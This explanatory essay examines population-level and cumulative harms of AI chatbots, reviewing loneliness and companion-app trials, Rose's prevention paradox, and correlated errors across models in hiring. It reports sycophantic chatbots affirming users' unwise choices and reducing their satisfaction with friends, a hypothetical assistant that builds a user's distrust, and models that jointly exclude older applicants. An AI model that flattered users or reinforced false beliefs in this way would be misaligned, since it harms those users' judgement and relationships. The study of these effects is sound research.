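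Large developers have more than enough users for trials of this size, but would find it harder to ask people how they are instead of counting clicks. Academic teams that recruit and pay their participants will struggle to reach 39,200 per group. Even with a million participants, a two-week trial would not measure the effects of two years of use, and Parikh and colleagues argue that existing experimental approaches cannot adequately capture chronic effects on a population.

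### Geoffrey Rose and the prevention paradox

Epidemiologists have long studied causes of disease that are hard to see in individuals. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic account in "Sick individuals and sick populations" (1985). Doctors ask why a particular patient fell ill. Rose argued that this is a different question from why a population has so much of a disease, and that the two questions may have different answers.

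He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. It varied about as much within one group as within the other, probably for mainly genetic reasons in both. But the whole distribution was higher in London, where high blood pressure was common, while the nomads had none. A researcher could learn exactly why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure was so common in London.

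Rose imagines a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared sick and healthy people there would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because people would differ only in their susceptibility. To find the real cause, they would have to look at a place or time with less smoking. If nearly everyone comes to use AI in much the same way, comparisons among users will have the same problem.

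A cause may explain little of the difference between individuals even when exposure to it varies. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), a commentary on Rose's paper, cites a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together accounted for only 7 percent of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer. Yet 95 percent of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes does little to predict whether they will. AI's effects should likewise not be dismissed merely because they explain little of the difference between one person and the next. But the example does not support the idea that slight effects matter, because smoking greatly raises each smoker's risk.

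Rose's figures on Down's syndrome fit that idea better. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk of having a baby with the condition, but because they had only about 1 percent of all babies, they accounted for just 13 percent of cases. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 in 1,000, yet they had 78 percent of all babies and 51 percent of those with Down's syndrome. A programme that concentrated on the mothers at highest risk would have missed most cases.

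This leads to what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Nearly everyone who wears a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it. The worry about AI is the reverse, that something which does little harm to each user does great damage in total. In both cases individuals have little reason to act. A driver may not bother with the belt, and a user who is one point lonelier will not complain to the developer.

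Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds the most vulnerable people and protects them, from a population strategy, which tries to shift the whole distribution of risk. AI developers already do some of each. As a high-risk strategy, Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helpline details when it finds them. Anthropic also trains its models to be less sycophantic, or less likely to tell people what they want to hear, which is a population strategy because it changes the replies all users get.

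Rose thought the two strategies were usually compatible but that finding and controlling the causes of illness in a population should take priority. In practice, the high-risk strategy tends to attract more support. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026), which applies Rose's ideas to drug and alcohol prevention, attributes this to the strategy's intuitive appeal, since it directs help to the people who seem most likely to benefit.

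The population strategy also has drawbacks, which Rose openly acknowledged. If each person stands to gain only a little, a small side effect can outweigh the gain. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) criticizes public health for adopting Rose's argument but forgetting his warnings.

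Changing an AI system for all its users can have side effects too. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more than its other models do. When asked to continue old conversations in which an earlier model may have been sycophantic, it corrected course 37 percent of the time, against 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic found that the pushback could feel excessive to users. A developer that made all its assistants more combative to prevent a tiny average harm could easily do more harm than it prevented.

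Rose was more willing to presume a measure safe if it removed an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco, than if it added something new, such as a drug. It is unclear whether a restriction on AI is more like removing an exposure or adding something new. Some people get real help from chatbots and would lose it under a restriction.

### When the average misleads

The population-shift calculation multiplies a small effect by a very large number of people, so a small error in the effect becomes a large error in the result. Suppose a trial with 4,800 people per group measures an average harm of 0.02 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty due to chance, would run from a benefit of 0.02 to a harm of 0.06. On the assumptions above, that could mean anything from 1.1 million fewer people in trouble per billion to 3.4 million more. Reporting only the central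 estimate of 1.1 million more would conceal that the trial had not established whether the product did any harm.

A bigger trial reduces random error but not bias. For instance, if slightly more of the unhappy participants drop out of one group, that alone may make the averages differ by 0.02. With a million people in each group, this difference would be highly statistically significant even though dropout caused it. Studies without random assignment are more prone to bias, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

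Even an accurate average does not determine how many people are badly affected, because that also depends on whether the whole population shifts together. Rose believed that it often does. He and Simon Day examined survey data from 52 populations in 32 countries, and in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) they reported that the average was closely related to the number of people at the extreme. The correlations (where 1 is a perfect match) were 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index (weight relative to height), 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for salt intake. Populations whose moderate drinkers drank more also had more heavy drinkers.

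These comparisons are between countries at one time, so they do not prove that raising the average in one country would raise the extremes by the same amount. For body weight, the upper extreme seems to rise by more. Razak and Corsi (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, used repeated surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. For each one-point rise in the median BMI, BMI rose by 1.57 points at the 95th percentile and 0.63 at the 5th. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, concluded that shifting the whole population may not be the best way to prevent obesity in adults.

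Stretching matters a lot in the loneliness example. An average rise of one point might mean that everyone becomes one point lonelier, or that one user in ten becomes ten points lonelier while the other nine don't change. In the second case, 3.63 percent of people would end up above 70, almost 14 million more per billion instead of 6 million, and the harm to those people would be large enough for them or their families to notice.

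The average effect can even be zero. If AI makes half its users five points lonelier and the other half five points less lonely, a comparison of averages will find no difference, no matter how many people take part. Yet the number of people in trouble would again rise by about 14 million per billion, because more users would cross the line into trouble than would come back over it. Researchers could detect this by checking whether the loneliness scores had become more spread out.

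Average usage figures have the same limitation. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's figure for the average teenager, and also its figure that fewer than 2 percent of teenagers chat for more than three hours without a break. Readers can learn almost nothing about that small group from the average. Long sessions are not harmful in themselves, so neither figure measures harm, but anyone worried about heavy use would want to study that group directly.

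A very small minority of users could suffer badly while a trial's average result barely changed. If AI raised the loneliness of one user in 1,000 by 50 points, a million people in every billion would be desperately lonely, but the average would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect that rise. They would do much better to look for these people through complaints, doctors' reports and interviews with the heaviest users.

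The remedy also depends on how the harm is distributed. If it is spread evenly across all users, warning or restricting the people at highest risk would do little, and the developer would have to change the product's ordinary behaviour. If instead one user in 1,000 is in serious danger, the developer can look for signs that identify those users and protect them without making the product worse for everyone else.

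## Harm that builds up over one person's repeated use

If a year of chatbot use leaves someone slightly lonelier, there may be no single conversation that caused this. To find the cause, researchers would have to study the interaction trajectory, which is the person's exchanges with AI over time and how the person changes. Several teams have now run randomised trials of this kind, most lasting two to four weeks. They found some small harms, some benefits and many effects they could not distinguish from zero.

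### How acceptable replies can add up

Li and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether other people can be trusted. In an invented version of this example, a friend cancels dinner with Dana at short notice, and Dana asks the assistant whether that was inconsiderate. The assistant replies that late cancellations can hurt and that it is natural to feel let down. A reviewer would rightly approve this reply.

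A week later, a colleague leaves Dana off an email, and Dana asks the assistant why people always take advantage of her. She would not have put it that way before the first conversation. The assistant, which has kept a note that Dana's friends are unreliable, remarks that this is not the first time someone has let her down and suggests some ways to set boundaries. A reviewer would see kind, practical advice and could not tell that the note is based only on Dana's account of one incident.

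In the fourth week, Dana asks for help politely declining a new invitation from the friend. The assistant writes a good message. A reviewer would find even less to object to than in the first reply, because the request no longer mentions a dispute. But if the friend cancelled dinner because of a sick child, Dana is giving up a friendship over a misunderstanding.

The replies changed Dana a little, so her next question took for granted what the previous one had asked. Meanwhile, the assistant's memory stored a guess as a fact. Media researchers use the term "reinforcing spirals" for a similar loop, in which people choose content that suits their views and the content then shapes what they choose next. Li and colleagues suspect that conversational AI could strengthen this loop. A social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but an assistant can write a new argument to meet the user's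 latest objection. People also use the same assistant for work, shopping and relationships, so a mistaken inference from one part of life can affect advice about another. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how the products work and do not claim to have measured it.

The order of events also matters. If the assistant had asked in the second week whether the friend had given a reason, the whole sequence might have gone differently. So accumulated harm depends on more than the number of small faults, and one good reply can undo several earlier faults.

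Nor does repetition guarantee that an effect keeps growing. Let *s* be the amount by which Dana's trust in people has fallen, in standard deviations. Each session lowers it by a further *a*, and between sessions she recovers a fraction *k* of the loss, because she meets people who treat her decently. Let *g* be the strength of the feedback, meaning how much harder each session pushes because of the loss so far. Then

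*s (after the next session) = (1 − k + g) × s + a*

With *a* = 0.01, *k* = 0.1 and no feedback, the loss levels off at *a/k* = 0.1, however long Dana keeps using the assistant. Feedback of *g* = 0.08 raises that level to *a/(k − g)* = 0.5. If *g* is as large as *k*, the loss never levels off.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the model helps explain why a short trial is hard to interpret. After 12 sessions, Dana's loss would be 0.07 without feedback and 0.11 with it. Few trials could detect that difference, even though the harm with feedback would eventually be five times as large.

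### What a review of replies leaves out

Li and colleagues define trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, which happens when safety work concentrates on catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Dana's case involves all three of the obstacles they list: salience, measurement and attribution. She has no shocking message to show anyone, nobody measured how much she trusted her friends before she first talked to the assistant, and she may have turned to it because she was already withdrawing from people.

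A complete record of Dana's chats would help but would not be enough to show whether they harmed Dana. Li and colleagues point out that a chat history leaves out how the user understood the replies and what else was happening in the user's life. They also warn against treating every change as harm, since people usually ask for advice because they want to change something. Researchers therefore have to say which outcome would be bad and why.

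The main objection they consider is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should depend on the role a company offers its product for, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less study than a permanent personal adviser. Privacy is a harder problem, because to detect trajectories like Dana's, a company would have to keep and analyse the same kind of intimate history that makes such products risky. Li and colleagues propose consent, limited retention and narrow processing, which would reduce the danger but also limit what the company could detect.

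*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a way to test for such harms. It describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months and gradually comes to depend on it, while each reply passes the standard safety tests. The paper identifies three faults in those tests. Most look at single exchanges, although some behaviour appears only after several turns. They assume that all users are alike, although models adapt to the person they are talking to. They also measure a model's behaviour rather than its effect on people, so a test can detect manipulative language in a reply without establishing that the language changes anyone's decision.

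Their alternative, interactive evaluation, follows a sequence of exchanges and records how the model and the user affect each other. A test in which a panel of people rates single replies is still static. A test with simulated users can count as interactive if researchers have checked its results against real people. By that standard, ImpactBench, which simulates six-turn conversations, only partly qualifies.

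To design such an evaluation, researchers start from a realistic situation, including why the person is using the system. They then write down how a behaviour of the model might affect the person, so that they know what to vary and what to measure. They also have to decide how to involve people. Live participants can be randomly assigned to different versions of the system, but they cost money. Chat logs show how people really behave and are numerous enough to reveal rare events, but ordinary users are not randomly assigned to different versions.

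Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues add that once an experiment has established that a behaviour harms people, developers can test for it cheaply with a static test. The per-model evaluation would then be sound, because research on a different unit of analysis had shown what to look for.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of which is the trial closest to Dana's story. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to talk to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, a neutral one, or none. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because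 uncritical agreement could do the most damage there.

Participants normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one (0.19 standard deviations). People who used it also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they did not spend less time with other people.

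Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judge their friends. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and a statistical analysis linked the fall in satisfaction to that narrower gap. The team also tested the more obvious explanation, that agreement makes people blame others. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more. This is some evidence against the Dana story, but one conversation is a weak test of a process that is supposed to take weeks.

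The trial is better evidence that an effect lasts than that it grows. The shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot appeared early and persisted. Of the ratings people gave after each session, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot rose over the three weeks, and it rose with the neutral chatbot too, though less steeply. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how well people felt understood by other humans, how open they were to being wrong, and how highly they rated themselves. The team had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the satisfaction result needs repeating.

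The satisfaction result also compares two chatbots. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly scores. The trial suggests that a chatbot that agrees with users is worse than a neutral one, but it doesn't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

Memory mattered less in these experiments than in Dana's story. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation, and the effects still appeared. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested memory directly. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most outcomes.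 Neither trial examined years of stored details or a mistaken note like the one about Dana's friends.

Kirk and colleagues were mainly interested in chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by degrees. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment grew over the same period, as users became sadder each week about conversations ending, and the sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. For roughly every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

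A test based on first impressions would have favoured the warmer versions and missed the later change, which supports studying trajectories. But the pattern is in people's ratings, which do not establish dependence. The warmer versions had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This rules out a large average harm over four weeks compared with a colder chatbot. Oddly, people assigned to discuss their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics.

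### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The standard deviation is that of participants' loneliness scores before the trial. On the loneliness scale used earlier, the difference would be one point. The published *p*-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

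Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.30. This doesn't show that the benefit grew, because the two intervals overlap heavily and only 442 people answered the later survey. It may not even show that the benefit outlasted the break, because the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, although the usage data that some participants shared did not confirm this.

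About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversation topics the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, during the break, the fourteen-day group saw more people in person and reported more social support, with no significant change in working hours. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked the chatbot.

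If that explanation is right, the harm comes from the contact with other people that AI use replaces. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot may not phone a parent to ask for it. The request and the correct recipe are harmless, and a reviewer could read any number of such exchanges without seeing the missed call. Longer transcripts would not help, and neither would a less flattering chatbot. The evidence for the explanation is fairly thin, though. Only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3 percent described little or no change in social life. The analysis that linked socialising to loneliness was exploratory.

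The trial has other weaknesses:

- Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up a technology for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.
- Those who kept to the fourteen-day break earned an $80 bonus, against $5.71 for the one-day break.
- More of the one-day group dropped out. About 74 percent of them completed the final survey of the study period, compared with 86 percent of the fourteen-day group. An analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.
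- The team planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, so, as with other small studies of slight effects, its significant estimate may well be too high.

Abstaining also had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not hold for people who would refuse.

The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent using it each day. This is what one would expect if people slowly lose the habit of asking others for help over months of use. But the team could not assign people to adopt ChatGPT early, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

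### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provided some of the most widely reported evidence of harm. In this four-week trial, run by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The team randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

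The first version of the paper warned that long daily use could reinforce problems such as reduced socialising. The updated version reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any outcome. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the team had not assigned usage time.

For example, suppose two participants both start with a loneliness score of 50. One goes through a break-up in the second week, begins talking to the chatbot for twenty minutes a day and finishes at 57. The other has an uneventful month, hardly uses it and stays at 50. The heavy user ended up lonelier, but might have finished at 60 without the chatbot, in which case it helped. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve the problem, because both participants started with the same score. To learn whether time with the chatbot causes loneliness, researchers would have to decide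 at random who spends more time with it.

The lack of a significant effect also does not show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than not having one, because every participant had one and the trial compared only versions of the product. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens to someone who talks to one for hours.

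Two longer studies were observational, meaning that people chose how much to use a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, even after the team adjusted for how much they were already doing both. This is some evidence for the middle of Dana's story, where earlier use changes what a person brings to the next conversation.

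Heavier users at the follow-up also spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time this way had lower wellbeing. But the team measured all three in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from company and turned to chatbots. The path from early use to later wellbeing was very weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.02 to 0.03.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but the reverse was not statistically significant. The direction of the relationship therefore depends partly on how researchers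 measure loneliness.

### Companion apps and what they replace

Other experiments found that chatbots made people less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not. In another of their studies, an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week. People felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard, which is close to the feeling that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues worry about.

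There is some evidence of benefit over longer periods. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely Chinese students who talked to the companion app Replika. Their loneliness was lower after one, three and five months.

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) was less encouraging. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 new students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The comparison may have slightly favoured the human partners because the students had briefly met them in person beforehand, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research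 review.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams compared the chatbot with different things. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect on wellbeing depends on what the person would otherwise have done.

| Study | Compared with | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | YouTube, or sitting with one's thoughts | 15 minutes | Lower with the chatbot |
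| De Freitas and colleagues | Talking to a stranger online | 15 minutes | About the same |
| UBC | A one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No difference |
| UBC | Texting another student | 2 weeks | Higher with the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the chatbot | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up AI assistants | 2 weeks | Higher with AI, by 0.10 standard deviations |

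Most of these results are consistent with each other. Spending an evening with a chatbot can be better than watching YouTube alone and worse than seeing a friend. Severely lonely students may gain from Replika because they have few people to talk to, while many of Zhao and colleagues' participants evidently had relatives and coworkers they could ask.

De Freitas and colleagues also found that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, but the UBC trial did not. The first team may have measured relief straight after a conversation and the second a lasting change, but nobody has tested that explanation. Studies also disagree about who is most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. However, Ibrahim,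 Hafner and colleagues found in their three-week trial that the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the main outcomes. If they are right, the harm is spread across ordinary users.

Tappin suggests using time diaries and abstinence trials like the one Zhao and colleagues ran to find out what chatbot use replaces. The answer may soon change, because once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, a person who gives it up for two weeks may find that friends are less available because they are talking to chatbots themselves.

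## The same errors across many models

When one AI system fails someone, they can often try another. Someone whose voice assistant mishears them can buy a different brand, and a rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere. This helps only if the second system doesn't make the same mistake. The 2020 study of speech recognition described earlier found that all five companies' systems made more errors on average with black speakers. But those averages could not show whether all five misheard the same people, or whether most people misheard by one system could have found another that worked for them.

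### Three employers and ten candidates

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues give a simple example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Three companies are hiring from the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20 percent. If all three reject the same two people, those two are shut out of every company. If each company rejects a different two, six people get one wrong rejection each, and all ten are still accepted by at least two companies. A per-model evaluation would give the same scores in both cases.

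Toups and colleagues tell the cases apart with a failure matrix, a table with one row for each person and one column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system fails that person and 0 otherwise. The average of a column is that system's error rate, which is what a per-model evaluation measures. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, meaning every available system fails that person. When every employer or model rejects the same applicant, researchers call it systemic exclusion.

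Even systems that have nothing in common will sometimes fail the same person by chance. Toups and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate with an independence baseline. If *k* systems have error rates *f₁* to *f_k* and err independently, the share of people whom all of them fail is

*expected systemic failure = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k*

If three companies each have an error rate of 20 percent and their errors are independent, all three will err on the same case 0.8 percent of the time. A higher rate means that the errors coincide more often than chance would explain. One possible reason is monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same or similar models.

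### Older commercial systems

Toups and colleagues applied the method to commercial systems that another team had tested each year from 2020 to 2022. One dataset, called DIGIT, contains 2,000 recordings for testing spoken command recognition. Microsoft's system got 21.7 percent of them wrong, IBM's 25.9 percent and Google's 47.2 percent. If the errors were independent, all three systems would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7 percent of the recordings, or about 53. All three failed on 12.9 percent, or about 258. When Microsoft's system got a recording wrong, the other two both got it wrong 59 percent of the time, compared with the 12 percent expected if the errors were independent.

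Joint failure exceeded the baseline in all eleven datasets, which also covered facial expressions and the sentiment of written text. But the rows in these tables represent recordings, images and texts rather than people. If a system gets a spoken command wrong once, the speaker can repeat it, so the DIGIT result does not mean that one speaker in eight cannot use the technology.

Another possible explanation for shared errors, besides monoculture, is that some cases are too hard for any system. Suppose one recording in eight is too garbled for any system to recognise, and the three systems err independently on the rest. All three would then fail on about 13 percent of recordings, almost exactly the rate Toups and colleagues observed, even if the systems shared no components.

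Toups and colleagues tested whether the systems fail together because some cases are harder than others. In one set of photographs of faces, ten people had labelled each expression. The systems failed together more often on photographs that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that people found easy. In a separate set of 656 images of skin lesions, two AI models failed together more often than chance on images that two dermatologists had both got wrong. On images that both dermatologists had got right, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. Difficulty therefore seems to explain part of the shared failure, possibly a large part. The researchers could not measure how much shared components contributed, because the companies disclosed so little about how they built their systems.

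The cause makes no immediate difference to a person whom every system fails, but it does affect the remedy. More variety among suppliers could help if the systems share a flaw, though not if the recording is garbled.

The tests also covered several years, so Toups and colleagues could check which errors a system corrected as it improved. Of the errors that an improving system could have corrected, 27 percent were on cases where all the other systems had also failed, but only about 10 percent of its corrections were on those cases. Amazon's sentiment analysis, for example, became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and a benchmark would rightly have recorded that improvement. But the number of systemic failures stayed the same, because Amazon's system corrected 78 of them and made new errors on 78 other cases that both rival systems already got wrong.

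Those cases may have been the hardest to fix, so this does not show that developers neglected them. All these systems are several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models fail together.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 language models and measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This measure excludes agreement on right answers, which is harmless and very common among good models. Two models that are each right 95 percent of the time, for example, must agree on at least 90 percent of the questions. The measure also partly accounts for hard questions, since difficulty may explain why both models are wrong without explaining why they give the same wrong answer.

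In one set of results, covering 71 models and questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set, covering 349 models and questions that usually had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Using several suppliers may therefore offer less protection against shared errors as models improve.

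Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a user who polled them all could not have known which one to believe.

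Leading models still get some of the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed on 16 of 480 questions from a mix of benchmarks and on 6 of 200 harder questions, about 3 percent of each set. The correlation between pairs of models would predict only 0.1 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The gap remained when the comparison included just one model from each provider. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged other models' answers. Their errors were correlated about as strongly between leading models from different providers (0.42 on average) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

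Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of these results, because they make correct answers look wrong. This matters most for the questions that every model was marked wrong on, because there are so few of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible mistakes in the key, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3 percent. So mistakes in the key were not the main cause of the errors in that test, although the models were small and the task was different.

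### Better selection and wider exclusion

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether such agreement would shut the same applicants out of jobs. They showed a language model a vacancy and two invented applicants and asked which one to interview. They created ten such pairs for each of 76 occupations, drawing the job titles, degrees and skills from patterns in online vacancies and career profiles.

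In each pair, the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest someone black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45, which produced eight versions. Each model judged every version 20 times, with that applicant listed first in half of the trials. Each model therefore made 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 decisions.

Bone and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten providers. A base model has learned to predict text, and a post-trained model has had further training, for instance on examples of good answers. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

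The exclusion rate was 5.6 percent with the base models and 17.3 percent with the post-trained ones. But the post-trained models also seemed to select better, since the match between an applicant's background and the vacancy explained 16.5 percent of the variation in these models' choices, compared with 9.3 percent for the base models.

These results fit together because one applicant in each pair has to lose. If ten models decided by tossing coins, nine or more would reject the same applicant only about 1 percent of the time. If all ten reliably picked the better-qualified applicant, they would all reject the weaker one, and about half of all applicants would count as excluded. The base models were closer to tossing coins. Post-training made the models respond more strongly to the same qualifications, so they rejected the same applicant more often. That would raise the exclusion rate even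 if none of the models had any demographic bias.

The increase from 5.6 to 17.3 percent therefore doesn't measure added unfairness. It also doesn't prove that the models became better recruiters, because Bone and colleagues measured the match by comparing the wording of profiles and vacancies. The candidates were invented, so they had no job performance to observe. Some of the added agreement may come from quirks the models share that have nothing to do with the candidates' ability.

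The age gap is better evidence of a problem, because the qualifications were the same in all eight versions. Post-training reduced older applicants' chances of an interview by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. With the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

An employer could find the age bias by testing its own model, since all ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. But finding out how many older applicants nearly all the models would reject requires comparing the models' decisions about the same applicants.

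The exclusion rate depends heavily on the task. When the researchers asked models to score one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, the rate was below 1 percent in every demographic group with the base models and between 47 and 55 percent with the post-trained ones. The rate again varied most by age. The profiles were also much shorter than real résumés, and all the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so an employer's system might behave differently.

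### From simulated hiring to real applicants

Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, and the simulation leaves out how employers respond when they cannot fill a post.

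*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real applicants from pymetrics, a company that screened people for employers by having them play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The algorithms recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a recruiter was unlikely to look at them.

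Among people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10 percent from all four. If the rejections had been independent and every position had had the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. That estimate is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but when the researchers used each position's own rate, they still found that more people were rejected from every position they had applied for than chance predicted. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten.

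The company usually trained different models for different positions, but it stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Someone who scored poorly on one model was therefore likely to score poorly on similar ones. In a few cases, two employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one had no second chance with the other.

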